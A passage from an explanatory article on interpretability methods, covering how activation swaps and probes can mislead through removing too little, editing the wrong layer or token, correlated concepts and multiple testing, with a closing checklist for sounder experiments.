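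Sometimes the edit removes too little, and removing a single direction could leave the model with enough information to answer correctly. In an unmodified Pythia-6.9B, Liu and Chen excluded the best DAS direction and the largest principal component, then ran DAS on the remaining dimensions. Swaps along the new direction still succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples, depending on the task. None of the 2,232 successes depended heavily on neurons outside their normal range, so these directions probably carried some of the model's real signal. After the researchers excluded 32 principal components, only 1% to 9% of swaps succeeded.

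If removing a concept's direction leaves the model's answer unchanged, the experimenter can check whether the concept is still present by training a new probe, or running DAS again, on the edited activations. The old probe can't show this, because it reads only the direction that was removed. If the new search still finds a usable signal, the unchanged answer is not evidence that the model ignores the concept.

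### The wrong layer or token

An edit also has no effect if it is made at a place the information hasn't reached yet or has already left. At the last token in GPT-2, swaps along a single direction for the name's position succeeded about 11% of the time in the residual stream entering layer 8 and about 69% of the time in the stream leaving it. At most earlier tokens, the success rate was close to zero, and combining 16 of them in the layer before raised it only to 3%.

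A token position that works for swaps in one model may fail in another. Liu and Chen ran most of their swaps at the subject's token. For "he" and "she", they recorded 6,732 successes in the unmodified Pythia-6.9B but only 1,053 in Qwen2.5-7B, where swaps at that token rarely changed the answer.

It therefore makes sense to swap the whole residual stream at each layer and token before searching for a direction. If the swap has no effect at one layer and token but a large effect at another, the first is probably the wrong place to study. Detecting the subspace illusion also requires comparing the effect of swapping along a direction with the effect of the whole swap.

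### Concepts that change together

An edit can target the right place and still remove two concepts at once. Suppose positive sentiment raises the first coordinate of an activation by 2, and being about films instead of restaurants raises the second by 2. If all the positive reviews are about films and all the negative ones are about restaurants, the difference of means is (2, 2). Removing this direction changes both coordinates, so a change in the model's output could come from either concept.

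A weaker correlation causes the same error, but smaller. If 80% of positive reviews and 20% of negative ones are about films, the difference of means is (2, 1.2). Balancing the topics within each sentiment gives (2, 0).

Joshi and colleagues describe the limiting case, in which two concepts always change together. If sentiment and topic do this, no method can identify them separately from the data, and more examples of the same kind won't help. The experimenter has to add positive restaurant reviews and negative film reviews, or limit the claim to the two concepts combined.

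Testing the model on the other concept shows whether the edit affected it too. After an edit to sentiment, the model should still be able to identify the review's topic. If it can't, but it can after a random edit of the same size, the sentiment edit probably removed some information about the topic as well. Swaps between reviews that differ only in sentiment avoid much of this problem, because the source and base have the same topic.

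### Searching until something works

BERT has 12 layers of 768 units, or 9,216 in total. If none of them were related to a concept, testing each at the usual threshold of p < 0.05 would still produce about 460 apparently significant units. Searching over token positions, penalties and definitions of the concept adds more chances of a false result.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which neuroscientists showed photographs to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Without a correction for the number of tests, the standard analysis found areas that seemed to respond to human emotions. The paper reproduces the mistake in a BERT model with random weights. Some of the model's activations had nominally significant correlations with the sentiment of film reviews, and a probe predicted the sentiment better than chance.

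Correcting for the number of tests removes the weak correlations but doesn't explain the probe. A random network still passes on information about the words in its input, and those words are related to sentiment. A better comparison is with the same analysis on networks whose weights are random. If B such networks are tested, the paper calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

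With 20 random networks the smallest possible p is 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099.

The results depended heavily on the baseline. For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of the network. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers significantly beat those on the random versions. In Pythia-160m, the embeddings of place names already predicted geographical coordinates with an R² of about 0.45. Passing them through random blocks lowered this to about 0.38 by the last layer, while the trained blocks raised it slightly. The trained layers may still contain the information, but a probe's success on them is weak evidence of what training added.

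The formula can cover a whole search if the score is the best result from that search. Suppose the best of BERT's 9,216 units scores 0.80, and the best unit scores at least 0.80 in 3 of 100 random networks. Then p = (1 + 3)/101, or about 0.04. Testing each unit separately, with the significance threshold divided by 9,216, would require more than 184,000 random networks.

Randomising the entire network is often too crude a control for an intervention, because a network that can't do the task has no answers to change. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests randomising a single block or using a partly trained version of the model. The random MLP in the GPT-2 experiment, a control of this kind, showed that DAS could succeed in a layer without learned weights, which no correction for multiple tests would have revealed.

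Beating a random network is still a low standard. Control tasks test how much a probe can memorise, which is a different problem. The experimenter should also report how large the effect is on new examples and how much it varies between random seeds.

### A checklist

1. Swap the whole activation at several layers and tokens before editing part of it. Distrust a direction that works where the whole swap fails.
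2. Use base and source inputs that differ only in the concept, and check that the edit leaves related concepts alone.
3. Compare the edit with random edits that move the activation equally far.
4. Check whether the edit still works when later neurons stay within their normal range.
5. Use a linear map, or show that a more flexible one fails on incompatible algorithms and random networks.
6. If the edit has no effect, search the edited activations for the concept again, swap in both directions, and edit components in groups.
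7. Compare direct and total effects to see whether later layers compensate.
8. Report everything you searched, repeat the search on suitable randomised networks, and measure the final effect on new examples.
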